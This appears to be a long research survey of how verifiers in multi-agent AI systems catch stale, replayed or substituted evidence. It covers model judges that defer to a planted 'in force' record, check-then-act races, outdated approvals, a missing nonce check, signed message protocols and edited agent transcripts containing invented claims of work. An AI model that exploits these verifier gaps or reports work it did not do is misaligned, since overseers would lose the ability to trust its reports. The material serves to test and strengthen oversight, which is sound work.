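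*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) is the closest test of larger models on outdated evidence. It used internet standards, which newer documents regularly replace. A model verifier read an answer that cited an old standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of both the old standard and its replacement. In some trials it also received a line from an official-looking record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the record's entries, so for 24 replaced documents the line wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

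| Model | Replaced documents caught from the texts alone | Caught when the record said "in force" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Large models can evidently recognise outdated evidence by reading it, so the score of zero in EvidenceNet should not be generalised to every model. But they lost much or nearly all of that ability when given a single reassuring line from a program. They also caught less outdated evidence when the line contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded.

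Something similar may have happened in EvidenceNet, where the verifier receives freshness data along with the dossier. The altered dossiers had passed the gate, so that data probably looked fine, and the models may have relied on it instead of reading the output closely. Zhang and colleagues could test this by withholding the freshness data. If this reliance is the cause, a larger model might not help much.

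When Shah and colleagues presented the record as an unverified note or warned that it was incomplete, the three larger models again caught most of the defects they had stopped catching. The improvement was statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5. The models also went back to wrongly objecting to some old standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

### What the rules leave out

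A deterministic gate can check only what somebody declared. If the contract for a new route doesn't require a backup path to keep working, EvidenceNet can accept a change that breaks the backup. The model verifier is unlikely to catch this, because nobody collected evidence about the backup.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using rules to check for defects that can be defined precisely, and they conclude that agreement between agents is not a reliable safeguard. They say that the benefit of the model verifier "remains unproven", which leaves open the possibility that it has one. Their experiments support these conclusions. The four defects had exact definitions, and for defects of that kind a rule is easiest to write and a model has least to add.

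A model might contribute more by proposing checks than by giving verdicts. In the system described in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models break an agent's work into claims and suggest a test for each, such as running a program or inspecting a file. A separate program computes the verdict, and no model can award a pass. The system never counts a final result as verified if the only support is the record of the agent's tool calls, because the delivered files themselves must be checked.

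Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.6-luna to pick the best of five attempts at each of 36 programming tasks on which some attempts had passed and others had failed. Their system picked a passing attempt for 30 tasks, compared with 24 when the same model only scored transcripts. Part of this gain may come from ties. Attempts with equally strong evidence share the top rank, and the scoring credits a task if any top-ranked attempt passed, so a system that ranked all five attempts equally could score 36 out of 36.

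A fair test of the model verifier in EvidenceNet would need defects that nobody has written a rule for yet. Zhang and colleagues propose unfamiliar observations whose meaning is uncertain, labeled by people who did not build the system. An example might be a warning in a router's output that could mean a harmless delay or a lost route. The test would also need many more than six sound dossiers, because a verifier that starts to reject unfamiliar output may reject harmless warnings too.

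## Results overtaken by a later change

EvidenceNet's version counter makes an observation stale as soon as a later command succeeds, even if the observation is only a second old. An observation from last year would still be valid if no command had succeeded since. This is sensible, because staleness depends on the order of events and not on age. Suppose that one agent produces a result at time *t*ₚ and another acts on it at time *t*ᵤ. The result is stale if something it depends on changed at a time *t*꜀ in between:

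*t*ₚ < *t*꜀ < *t*ᵤ

A result becomes wrong when the thing it describes changes, whatever the result's age, *t*ᵤ − *t*ₚ. A year-old hash of a file is still correct if nobody has edited the file. A bank balance that an agent read a second ago is wrong if a payment has gone through since. Expiry dates fit the same rule, because an expiry is a change that somebody scheduled in advance.

Older results are more likely to be stale. If changes come at random at an average rate *λ*, a result of age *a* is stale with probability 1 − e^(−*λa*). For a file that people edit once an hour on average, that is 0.03% after one second and 15% after ten minutes. An age limit, which some signed messages carry, can keep this probability low, but it cannot identify the stale results. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, reject fixed time limits for approvals because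 a short limit discards the decisions of people who take their time, and a long one accepts approvals that rapid edits have made stale.

### Two agents and ten credits

A result can become outdated almost immediately when two agents work at the same time. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Agent A is about to transfer 1 credit from Alice's account, and agent B is about to transfer 1 from Bob's. Before each transfer, a program reads the team's total and checks it against the limit.

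| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program reads 9, and 9 + 1 is within the limit | | 9 |
| 2 | | The program reads 9, and 9 + 1 is within the limit | 9 |
| 3 | Transfers 1 credit | | 10 |
| 4 | | Transfers 1 credit | 11 |

Both checks were correct when the program made them, but A's transfer made B's check out of date before B acted on it. Programmers call this a *check-then-act race*. The transfers come from different accounts, so a database that only looked for two changes to the same account would miss the conflict, which is over the team's total. Both checks read that total, and both transfers change it.

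Peng and Wu count an outcome as correct if running the operations one at a time, in some order, could have produced it. In that order, each decision must follow from the state immediately before it. If A goes first, the total rises to 10 and the program must refuse B. If B goes first, it must refuse A. Neither order allows both transfers, so an outcome with both is wrong. The operations may overlap in practice, as long as some such order would produce the same outcome.

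A canary for this fault has to specify the order of events, because each request is sound on its own. The tester submits both requests so that both checks finish before either transfer begins. The matched control can use the same order with 8 credits already spent, in which case both transfers should go through.

Peng and Wu ran the pair of transfers on a prototype called MasuGate and on several alternatives. In one alternative, Cedar, an existing engine for access rules, judged each request using a total supplied by the calling program, and both transfers went through. In a larger test with 256 operations, this arrangement let through about 81 on average, while every arrangement that protected the total between the check and the transfer let through exactly 50. Cedar applied its rule correctly to the numbers it received, so the fault lies in how the developer connects the engine to the data.

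If a person has to approve the transfer, the gap between check and action can grow to hours. Suppose A's request goes to a manager when the total is 9, and B spends the last credit while the manager is deciding. The system can check the total again when the approval arrives and refuse A, which wastes the manager's time. Or it can reserve A's credit from the start. The approval then remains usable, but B has to go without the credit even if the manager says no.

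### Changes that leave the value the same

Comparing current values can miss a change, as Heng (2026) shows with a small pipeline in *Global Coherence*. Eight sources each feed three derived documents, and each document records its source's revision. The test reissues one source as a new revision with the same value after planning but before commit, the point at which the changes take effect. The three documents derived from that source now cite an outdated revision, although their values are still correct.

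With checks of the current values, the pipeline committed the outdated documents in all 8 cases. A list of affected documents that the program drew up during planning also failed in all 8, because the reissue came later. Two guards that reread the source revisions at commit allowed no unsafe commits in the same 8 cases. Heng built the pipeline to trigger the fault every time, so the results show how the fault can occur but not how often it does.

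Whether such a commit does harm depends on what the document is for. If only the number matters, the old document is as good as a new one, and refusing it wastes work. But if a supplier reissues a price list with the same price and new delivery terms, an offer based on the old list would be wrong. Heng's criterion is that a system should remember where a result came from exactly when this affects which later actions are valid.

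Heng also tested agents on τ²-bench Telecom, a simulated support desk for a phone company. In two tasks, a figure in the company's records changed after the agent had read it and before the agent acted. A conventional guard checked each action against the company's rules and current records. In all ten runs it allowed an action based on the old figure, because the action broke no current rule. A second guard recorded what the agent had read and checked that all of it was still current. It allowed no such action in ten runs. The benchmark's own grader gave full marks with either guard, so the score did not reveal the fault.

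An agent's report that it has finished a job can also become outdated. In three other tasks, Heng undid a change after the agent had made it. With the conventional guard, the agent carried on as if the job were done, and the average score was 0.07 out of 1. When a monitor sent one notice that the change no longer held, the agent made the change again in all 15 runs. Heng also caused these failures deliberately, and used only one model, gpt-6-sol, as the agent throughout.

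The second guard depends on a complete *read set*, the list of everything that influenced the agent's decision. The reads in an ordinary database program are explicit, but a language model may place an order because of a quote it read five turns earlier, and the order need not mention the quote. To be safe, a developer could count everything in the model's context as read, but then many harmless changes would block the agent.

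### An approval that nobody had revoked

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a similar fault on an experimental DeepSeek system in which an agent's file changes wait for approval. Here the approval remained in force throughout, whereas ReplayBench's changed-context case used a revoked approval. If the file starts at revision 7, the events are as follows.

1. Session 1 reads the file at revision 7 and asks for approval to overwrite it.
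2. Session 2 gets its own approval and writes revision 8.
3. Session 1's approval comes through.
4. The dispatcher, the program that carries out approved actions, checks who is asking, which file and operation the approval covers, and whether the permission is still in force. Everything is in order.
5. The dispatcher carries out Session 1's write, which replaces Session 2's newer work.

Zhang and colleagues attempted eight runs with live models. Three ended during setup, and in only one of the other five did the system release a valid approval for a file that had since changed. This shows that the overwrite can happen in this system, but one case is too few to estimate how often it would.

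A dispatcher can respect every revocation and still act on an approval whose target has since changed. Such a dispatcher would get a perfect score on a test set whose only outdated approvals are revoked ones, so testers need separate canaries for approvals that remain in force after their target has changed.

In 300 scripted cases, Zhang and colleagues compared the original dispatcher with one that also checks whether the file is still at the approved revision. The original carried out all 160 outdated writes. The new one blocked all of them and applied all 140 valid writes, including 100 that somebody had approved again after the file changed. This perfect score is to be expected on such cases, because the check is an exact comparison of revision numbers.

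Even an identifier can go stale if a system reuses it. Zhang and colleagues describe this in vLLM, software that runs language models and divides its working memory into numbered blocks. A report that data failed to load into a block may arrive after vLLM has given the block to another request. If the report contains only the block's number, vLLM may stop or rewind the wrong request. Their fix counts how many times vLLM has reassigned each block and accepts a report only if the count in it is current. They produced the fault with a simulated loader and did not show that a deployed loader could cause it.

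### The gap between comparing and writing

Comparing revisions before the write would have prevented this overwrite, because Session 2 had already finished. It would not help if Session 2 wrote slightly later:

| Step | Event | Revision of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dispatcher compares the approved revision, 7, with the current one, 7 | 7 |
| 2 | Session 2 writes its version | 8 |
| 3 | The dispatcher writes Session 1's version over it | 9 |

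The comparison is itself a result, and it went stale between steps 1 and 3. Making it later shortens the gap without closing it.

To close the gap, the comparison and the write must be *atomic*, meaning that no other write can happen between them. The dispatcher sends a single request asking the storage system to check that the file is still at revision 7 and, if it is, write the new version. If both sessions send such a request, the first succeeds and raises the revision to 8, so the second fails.

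According to Heng, a version check at commit can give the same result as if the agents had taken turns. This requires that every proposed change record everything it depended on, that every write raise the version of what it changes, and that the check and the write be atomic. If an administrator edits the database directly without raising the version, the second condition fails and no check at commit will detect the edit. Peng and Wu also require every change to the protected data to go through the controlled route.

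A single lock on the whole system would also prevent the race, but agents with unrelated work would have to wait. Peng and Wu's prototype locks only what the check and the action depend on, such as one team's budget. A developer has to declare these dependencies. Declaring too many makes agents wait unnecessarily, and leaving one out lets the race happen again.

Another option is to divide the budget beforehand, so that no agent's use of it can invalidate another's check. Heng tried this with teams of agents, with a limit of 20 commands per team. Teams without any enforcement exceeded the limit in all five runs, and teams that could see the live count exceeded it in four of five. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for one role and 6 for another prevented any excess in five runs, as did a program that refused the 21st command. With quotas, however, one role cannot use commands that another has left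 over. The teams that could see the live count may have ignored it, so a race did not necessarily cause them to exceed the limit.

Sometimes the receiver can avoid the problem by acting on the version that the result describes. If all 212 tests passed on version 41, that result still holds after a colleague creates version 42, so B can release version 41. Heng describes the same choice for an agent that quotes a price for a named version of a design. This approach works for releases and quotes, where the older version is still available, but not for a budget, where only the current total counts.

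An atomic step also needs one system that holds both the version and the thing to be changed. If the action is a payment through an outside bank, the check and the payment are separate steps unless the bank accepts a conditional request.

### The replay that should have failed

A verifier can establish order without a clock by issuing a challenge. Project Veraison develops open-source software that judges whether a computer is in an approved state. On some computers, a security chip called a TPM signs a *quote*, which summarises measurements of the computer's software. The verifier first sends a new random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in the signed quote. Nobody could have known the number beforehand, so a quote that contains it must be newer than the challenge.

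This works only if the verifier compares the two numbers. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) reports that one of Veraison's schemes did not compare them. Sokolov was using Veraison to try to reproduce four verdicts from an earlier experiment with a simple verifier. The verdicts were for a sound quote, a quote whose recorded outcome somebody had swapped, a forged quote and a replayed quote. Veraison gave the expected verdicts for the first three but accepted the replay, so Sokolov read the source code and found that the scheme checked the signature and the measurements but never the nonce.

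The gap was easy to overlook because Veraison had copied the current session's nonce from its own challenge into its report, which made it look as though the program had checked it. Sokolov then read the code of four more schemes and found that three compared the nonces and one, also for TPMs, did not. A canary can therefore expose a missing check that a reader of the reports would assume was there.

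Sokolov's repair adds one line that extracts the nonce from the quote and a rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With the repair in place, an identical quote passed in its own session and failed in a later one. Sokolov used a software imitation of a TPM, but a real chip would not have made the comparison that the original verifier omitted.

The repair also shows why controls are necessary. The software writes the two nonces as text in 64-symbol alphabets that use different characters for two of the symbols. A rule that compared the texts directly would still reject replays, but it would also reject about 74% of sound quotes with 32-byte nonces, because at least one of those two symbols appears in that share of nonces. Sokolov's rule converts one alphabet to the other before comparing them.

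Sokolov reported the gap in June 2026. In July, a contributor proposed a change that extracts the nonce and adds tests for replays, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include the comparison rule.

A matching nonce proves only that the chip signed the quote after the challenge. Somebody may still alter the computer after the signing but before another system relies on the verdict.

### The cost of discarding good results

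Strict freshness rules can discard many results that are still good. With a single counter like EvidenceNet's, a change to one object also makes the results about every other object count as stale.

*Selective revalidation* avoids this by recording what each result depended on and repeating the work only if one of those things has changed. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) explains it with an agent that is about to refund $73 and notify an internal helpdesk. A program has worked out what the action will do, reading the amount and the destinations but not the dashboard's colour theme. Current policy allows up to $80 per refund.

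| What changes | Is the analysis still valid? | May the agent go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The dashboard's theme | Yes | Yes, if current permissions and the budget allow it |
| The refund, to $50 | No, the program must repeat it | Possibly, under the same permission |
| The notification's destination, to one outside the company | No, the program must repeat it | No, the permission does not cover it |
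| The limit per refund, to $40 | Yes | No, $73 is over the limit |

When the limit falls to $40, the analysis still correctly describes what the refund would do, but the agent is no longer allowed to issue it. Wang therefore lets the system reuse only the analysis. The system must still check permissions, limits and the remaining budget each time.

In Wang's tests, reuse lowered the total cost by only 3.5% in the JavaScript version and 1.8% in the Python version, compared with repeating every check on the same compact input. In each language, the data for five of the twelve groups of cases were also consistent with no saving. The inputs were 144 cases written for the study, which has not been peer-reviewed. An earlier comparison did not show that reuse had lower costs than an ordinary cache in protected storage. The savings should be larger when repeating a check means running tests for hours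 or asking a person to approve something again, but Wang did not measure this.

Selective revalidation also carries the risk that the receiver will accept a stale result because the record of dependencies leaves one out. A single counter that rises with every change avoids this risk and can only cause unnecessary work. Suppose that each change lets the receiver skip 99 checks at $1 each, saving $99, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a missing dependency leads to a mistake. Selective revalidation is worth it if the mistake costs $10,000, since the expected loss is $10, but repeating all the checks is cheaper if the mistake costs $200,000, since the expected loss is then $200.

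## Signed evidence and the substitutions its verifiers missed

A receiver can compare versions only if it has a trustworthy record of them. Inside one system, a gateway can keep that record. When the agents belong to different teams or organisations, the evidence has to travel with the message, and the receiver must check it without access to the sender's system. Researchers have built verifiers for this kind of evidence. The signatures and hashes worked as intended, but testing showed that the verifiers still accepted some false results.

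### A refund request with evidence attached

In Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages, a separate service, the signer, holds the keys and records each agent's tool calls. It keeps the log as a *Merkle tree*, hashing every record and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. It signs the root together with the number of records to make a *checkpoint*. To prove that a record is in the log, the sender supplies the record and one neighbouring hash per level, and the receiver recalculates the root. Each proof takes 4 hashes for the 9-record log in the example below, and would take 20 for a log of a million records.

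Agent A wants agent B to refund $120 on order 81, and claims that Alice has approved it.

1. A asks the signer for permission to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81. The signer records the request and its own decision to ask a person.
2. The signer records the question it puts to Alice, and then her answer.
3. Alice approves, so the signer issues a *grant*, a signed permission with exactly the terms she saw, valid for one hour.
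4. A writes the message to B. It contains the refund request, the claim about Alice, the grant and the three log records with their proofs.
5. The signer confirms that the message names A as its sender, adds an identifier, a time and a nonce, and signs everything.
6. B's verifier checks the signature, that the message is addressed to B and has not arrived before, and that $120 is within the grant. It then follows the records from Alice's answer to the question, from the question to the decision, and from there to the grant.

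B can do all of this offline, in about a millisecond. How far it can rely on each part depends on who set it.

| Part | Who sets it | What B can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Refund request, claims, choice of records | A | Only that A sent them |
| Sender's name | A, but the signer refuses to sign a wrong one | The message comes from A |
| Identifier, time, nonce | The signer | A did not backdate or repeat the message |
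| Approval | Alice, and the signer records it | Alice approved these terms |
| Result of a command that A ran | A, and the signer records it | Only that A reported it |
| Result of a command that a separate executor ran | The executor, and the signer records it | The command ran with this result |

The verifier marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. If A asks for $500 instead, the verifier rejects the message because the grant's limit is $200. If somebody changes one digit of a record's hash, the claim fails and the verifier rejects the message. If A adds that the refund tests passed but attaches no evidence, the verifier accepts the message and marks that claim unproven.

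### When a logged record is only the agent's word

Suppose A runs the refund tests itself and reports to the signer that they passed. The signer logs the report. The record is genuine, and B can verify that it is in the log, but it proves only that A made the report. If a verifier accepted any logged pass as proof that the tests passed, it would accept a false report once A had it logged.

The protocol therefore labels self-reported results T1 and results from an executor outside the agent's control T2. Only a T2 result can prove that a test passed. The signer chooses the label based on which authenticated program delivered the result, and stores it in a field that the agent cannot fill, so an agent cannot change the label by writing "T2" in its report. In the benchmark, the verifier marked all 72 claims that rested only on self-reports as unproven.

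The verifier also relies on the executor to record the correct tool name. It uses that name to decide whether a call could have been a test run, so an executor could pass off a successful web request as a test run by recording it under the name of a command-line tool. Ghosh's specification forbids this, but B's verifier cannot detect it.

### What 926 messages uncovered

Ghosh built the benchmark's 926 messages from real test suites, web requests, file writes and approvals. The 712 false messages belong to 16 classes, such as invented events, edited records, replays and widened permissions. The labels came from what had happened, such as the result of a suite's latest run, and not from any verifier. The protocol rejected 626 of the false messages, accepted 76 but marked something as unproven, and accepted 10 outright.

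A receiver that checked only the signature would have accepted 643, because the signer does not check whether a claim is true. Ghosh also modelled existing schemes for payment permissions, public logs and signed web requests. A receiver that required all three to agree would still have accepted 365. This comparison is rougher because the models follow the published specifications and do not run the actual software.

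Of 83 honest messages, the verifier accepted 69 in full and 12 with a mark, and rejected 2. In both rejected messages, the agent truthfully claimed to have reached a web server, but the server had returned a "not found" error and the log recorded only that the call had failed. The protocol proved 76 of 78 honest claims (97%), below Ghosh's target of at least 99%. It also missed the target of accepting no false messages.

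Two separately written verifiers checked every message. In a first run with 879 messages, they disagreed on 5, all of which contained a number such as 1e400, which is too large for the usual number format. One verifier read it as infinity, while the other reported an error. A dishonest sender could exploit such a difference by looking for the more lenient receiver. Both verifiers now reject these numbers, and they agreed on all 926 messages in the final run.

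The mistakes both verifiers made were more serious. In the first run, both accepted 13 false messages besides the 10 that remain. In seven of these 13, an agent had fetched a page from the address 0127.0.0.1. Under the specification, as in some programs, a leading zero marks a number as base eight, so 0127 means 87. The test computer ignored the zero and connected to 127.0.0.1, so the verifiers accepted as proven a connection to 87.0.0.1 that never happened.

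The other six messages cited a real approval, but for a different call or a smaller refund, such as $5 when the request was for $50. The protocol left it to the receiver to compare the two amounts, and a receiver that acted on the verdict alone did not compare them. The two verifiers share no code but follow the same specification, so they shared both mistakes. Their agreement shows that the specification is clear enough for two programs to apply it the same way, but not that it is correct.

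Ghosh then changed the rules. An address with a leading zero no longer counts as proof, and a sender can ask the verifier to check that an approval covers the present request. If a request requires an approval, only an approval that passes this check counts. The final score therefore comes from a benchmark that Ghosh had already used to revise the protocol. The protocol accepted 23 of 687 false messages (3.3%) in the first run, compared with 1.4% at the end. The earlier figure is probably the better guide to how it would handle kinds of false messages that Ghosh has not yet considered.

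### Ten records that were true when written

The paper's introduction describes all 10 remaining false acceptances as outdated test runs, but the detailed results show that only five were. In the other five, an agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version. Every record was genuine and came from an executor outside the agent's control.

These claims state that an event happened. To rely on one for a decision about the present, B needs two statements to be true:

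- some record *i* shows that the tests passed, and
- no event after *i* has undone that result.

A proof from the log establishes that a record is genuine, but it cannot establish that the sender has shown every relevant record. The sender chooses which records to show and can leave out a later failure. Adding more genuine records does not rule out such an omission.

The verifier missed every message whose only fault was a stale proof, but the overall rate of 1.4% does not show this. The benchmark had 40 messages with stale proofs, and 30 of them also had a defect in the evidence itself, such as records newer than the checkpoint that came with them. The verifier stopped those 30 and let the other 10 through.

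Ghosh proposes three checks for a receiver that acts on the current state:

- **Age.** B refuses evidence if its oldest record was more than a set time old when the signer signed the message. The oldest record counts because A could otherwise add a recent, irrelevant one.
- **Last change.** If B knows when the program last changed, it refuses any evidence from before that.
- **File contents.** If the claim concerns a file that B holds, B hashes its own copy and compares the result with the hash in the claim.

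In the earlier example, a colleague merges new code between A's tests and the release. A two-hour age limit would accept A's hour-old report, while the check on the last change would reject it if B knew about the merge. Comparing the file's contents is the most reliable of the three checks because it examines the file itself, though the check-then-act race remains if somebody can change the file before B uses it. The 10 acceptances come from the protocol without these checks.

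Ghosh has also designed two additions for a later version. In one, the signer adds to every message a pointer to the last record of A's session, and A has to supply every record between the test and that point. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so A could not omit a failed run without creating a visible gap. This adds about 1 KB per record. But it would not reveal the colleague's merge, because that happened outside A's session.

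The second addition would catch a substituted version of the program. The executor takes a fresh copy of a named version, tests it and records the version's identifier. B then compares this identifier with that of the version it is about to release. The copy has to be fresh because a settings file in A's own folder could change how the tests run without changing the identifier.

### Seventeen damaged bundles

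Sometimes the check happens months later, in a dispute between organisations that can no longer access each other's systems. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a verifier built for this situation. Its example is a medical workflow with four messages. A family doctor's agent refers a patient, a consultant's agent orders an MRI scan, a laboratory's agent sends the result, and an insurer receives a claim for payment.

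For each message, the system keeps a *bundle* of evidence: the signed message, a proof that the log includes it, a signed checkpoint, a witness's second signature on that checkpoint, and a chain of permissions showing who acted for whom. If there is an earlier checkpoint, the bundle also includes a proof that the log has only grown since then. An insurance claim depends on a scan result, so when the verifier checks a claim, it also looks up and checks the scan result's bundle.

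A policy setting determines which checks are compulsory, and the verifier accepts a bundle only if it passes all of them. Turning off a check can never cause a rejection, but it can let a faulty bundle through, so whoever chooses the setting also chooses which faults the verifier can miss.

For the first test, the researchers created 17 faulty cases, each by making one change to a valid bundle. For example, they edited the message, replaced a hash in a proof, damaged a signature, removed the earlier result or altered its case label. With every check turned on, the verifier rejected all 17.

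In a second test, the researchers put intact evidence in the wrong place. They used results from another case or another examination, permissions for another message, a witness's signature on another checkpoint, and log evidence for another message. They tried each of these five substitutions in ten artificial workflows under five policy settings, for a total of 250 attempts. The verifier rejected 240. The other 10 used permissions for another message under a setting that turned off the permission check, so the researchers had expected them to pass.

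### Two valid results from one case

The researchers then tried a substitution that was not among the five. Suppose a laboratory has sent two results, R1 and R2, for one patient and one examination, and the insurance claim is based on R1. The verifier uses an identifier in the claim to locate R1. The researchers put R2 in that location, and the verifier accepted the claim in all 50 attempts. R2 was the later result, so they repeated the test with an earlier one, and the verifier again accepted all 50.

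Every signature was valid because nobody had altered anything that carried one. The signature on the claim covered its text, including the identifier. The laboratory had signed R2, and the log contained it. For whichever result *R* the verifier found, it checked that

Valid(*R*) ∧ type(*R*) = scan result ∧ case(*R*) = case(claim) ∧ examination(*R*) = examination(claim)

All four conditions hold for both R1 and R2. None of them requires *R* to be the result the claim cited. The identifier could not be used to check this either, because no signature tied it to the contents of a particular result.

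This is misattribution, because the verifier attributes the claim to a result that the claim was not based on. It can matter if R2 corrects R1, because a reviewer would then judge the claim by findings its author never cited. If the substitute is the older result, the claim may also appear to rest on a finding that the laboratory has withdrawn. The program that issued the claims required the right result, and only the later verifier was less strict.

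The revised claim includes a fuller reference, which the claim's signature covers. The reference contains the hash of the result's message, the key of the agent that sent it, the message's position in the log, and the details of the checkpoint. The verifier computes the same values for whatever it finds and compares them with the reference. R2 has a different hash, so the comparison fails. The reference includes the position because the same message can appear in the log twice, with the same hash. The old identifier is now used only to find the result, so the claim still passes if the verifier finds R1 under another name.

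The new verifier rejects claims signed under the old format, even if they are sound, because they do not contain the reference. To accept them, it would have to guess the reference.

### What 1,920 calls establish

Alshammari and Bahsi compared the old and the corrected verifier in 1,920 calls, and wrote down the expected verdicts beforehand.

| What the verifier received | Old verifier | Corrected verifier |
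|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence | 350 accepted | 350 accepted |
| The right result under another name | 50 accepted | 50 accepted |
| A wrong result or a wrong log entry | 200 accepted | 200 rejected |
| A claim in the old format | 50 accepted | 50 rejected |
| A malformed reference or identifier | Not tested | 120 rejected |
| Other faults and missing evidence | Not tested | 460 rejected, 40 accepted |

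The 40 acceptances in the last row were correct, because in each the policy setting did not require the missing evidence.

All 1,920 verdicts matched the researchers' expectations, but not all of them were right. The matches include 200 cases in which the old verifier accepted wrong evidence, as the researchers expected because they already knew about the fault. The evidence for the correction is the contrast in that row, together with the 400 calls with the right evidence, which both verifiers accepted.

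Those 200 calls cover only 40 distinct cases, four kinds of wrong reference in each of ten workflows, and the researchers ran each case under five policy settings. The repeated runs show that no setting turns off the comparison of references, but they add no new wrong references. Alshammari and Bahsi say that the calls are not independent, and they do not estimate how often the verifier would accept false evidence.

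The correction does not establish that R1 is the latest result either. If the laboratory replaces R1 after somebody has signed the claim, the reference still matches and the verifier still accepts the claim. The correction ties the claim to the right record, but as in Ghosh's protocol, that record may no longer be valid.

A further test used damaged files, such as broken text or fields of the wrong type. In 400 calls, the verifier rejected 120 files and stopped with an unhandled error on the other 280. It accepted none, which is safe if the calling program treats a missing verdict as a refusal. If the program carries on without a verdict, the file gets through. After a repair, the verifier rejected all 400.

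### The same fault before and after hashing

A hash can reveal a change only if somebody computed it before the change. In *A2A-CaseVerify*, Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) tested changes made before and after hashing, using a similar medical workflow and a verifier that judges a whole case at once. The verifier hashes every event and every link between an event and the one it depends on. It combines these hashes into one root for the case, which the reviewer must obtain from a trusted source. It then compares the hashes and separately applies rules about which events a valid claim needs.

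The researchers made 13 faulty versions of one sound case, and the verifier rejected all of them. Eight of these versions form pairs, in which one version has a fault that arises before the system records the hashes and the other has a similar fault that arises afterward.

| Fault | What catches it if it arises after hashing | What catches it if it was there before hashing |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory result is missing | The root does not match | The list of required events |
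| An event has the wrong case number | The event's hash does not match | The rule that all events share one case |
| The events are in the wrong order | The event's hash does not match | The rule about their order |
| A link to an earlier event is wrong | The link's hash does not match | The rule that every link leads to an existing event |

In the right-hand column, the root can be correct even though the laboratory result is missing. If the result was already missing when the system computed the root, the hashes match the incomplete case. Of the other five versions, the rules catch those in which the researchers left out the doctor's opening of the case, the order or a required receipt. The hashes catch those in which they changed a message or its contents after hashing.

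A tester who planted faults only in finished bundles would never exercise the rules on the right. But this suite assumes that a case contains at most one event of each type, so it doesn't test a case with two valid laboratory results, which the other verifier got wrong. The hash of a link covers the hashes of both events it joins, so swapping a result after hashing should change the root. If the wrong result was already in place before hashing, the root would match, and the verifier would presumably accept it because the rules require only a linked laboratory result from the same case.

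### What a perfect score is worth

The first bundle verifier rejected all 17 faulty cases in its test suite but could not detect a swapped result. The researchers had designed each case to test a check that the verifier already had. Such a suite can show only whether existing checks work, so it cannot reveal a missing one. Had the cases instead been a random sample of the faults that occur in service, the score would have implied a detection rate of at least 84%, at 95% confidence.

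Suppose a share *u* of the faults in service are of kinds the suite leaves out. Even if the verifier's perfect score carries over to the kinds it includes, the detection rate in service could be anywhere from 1 − *u* to 1. If *u* is one fifth, the verifier may miss up to one fault in five. Adding more cases of the kinds already in the suite does not narrow this range, and the score does not indicate how large *u* is.

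A fixed suite is most useful after somebody changes the verifier. Alshammari and Bahsi later added receipts, which a receiver uses to confirm that it has admitted a message. They turned off the receipt requirement and reran the 1,920 calls and the damaged-file tests, and every verdict was the same as before. That is good evidence that the new code had not broken the old checks.

A tester can look for missing checks by starting from what the verifier compares. For each reference in a message, the tester can prepare two valid objects that match in every field the verifier examines, then swap them. This method revealed the fault with R1 and R2. For each event that counts as proven, the tester can add a later event that undoes it, as Ghosh did with the tests and the files.

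Cases that the verifier fails should stay in the test suite. Ghosh had planned to revise the protocol until it met all its targets, but stopped when fixing the remaining failures would have required a new message format, and kept the 10 stale messages in the count as false acceptances. Without them the score would have been 702 out of 702, and a developer who read only the score would have had no reason to add a freshness check.

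## Edited transcripts and final states

A tester can also make canaries from an agent's ordinary work by editing the transcript of a run or changing the final state, meaning the files and database entries the agent leaves behind. Most studies that do this concern the work of a single agent, but they are relevant to handoffs because the verifier has the same task there. When agent A reports that it has finished a job, agent B has to judge from A's transcript and the final state whether the report is true.

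### One edit per pair

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, started from recorded runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant, for example auditing a user's subscriptions. They made 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of edit. Each pair has a faulty version and a matched control, and each version comes with a statement about the run that the verifier must judge true or false. The table gives six of the kinds of edit.

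| Edit in the faulty version | Matched control | Statement to judge | Right answer, faulty version | Right answer, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a successful call and its output | Keeps both | The agent made this call successfully | False | True |
| Turns a successful output into an error | Keeps the success | The call finished without an error | False | True |
| Moves a call to after the final reply | Keeps it before the reply | The call came before the reply | False | True |
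| Adds a claim about an action that the agent never took | Adds a claim that the transcript confirms | The agent did what it claims | False | True |
| Adds a message to an outsider that nobody requested | Has no such message | The agent sent an unrequested message | True | False |
| Turns a successful output into a service error | Keeps the success | The agent attempted this action | True | True |

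Editing a transcript so that a successful call returns an error should change the verdict if the verifier is checking whether the call succeeded, but not if it is checking whether the agent tried. An agent that calls a booking service while the service is down gets no booking, but it did try to make one. A verifier that rejects every transcript that contains an error would wrongly report that the agent never tried.

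Some controls are edited too. When the faulty version has an invented claim, the control has an added true claim, so a verifier can't identify the fault just by noticing an extra sentence. Sanayei and colleagues also excluded runs in which the agent made the same successful call twice, because removing one call would leave the statement true.

They tested five verifiers, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and tested two of them again with the full transcript.

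| Verifier | What it can examine | Faulty versions judged correctly | Controls judged wrongly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Transcript and final state | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric with transcript | Reply and transcript | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf with transcript | Transcript and final state | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Transcript and final state | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
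| Gandalf | Reply and final state | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
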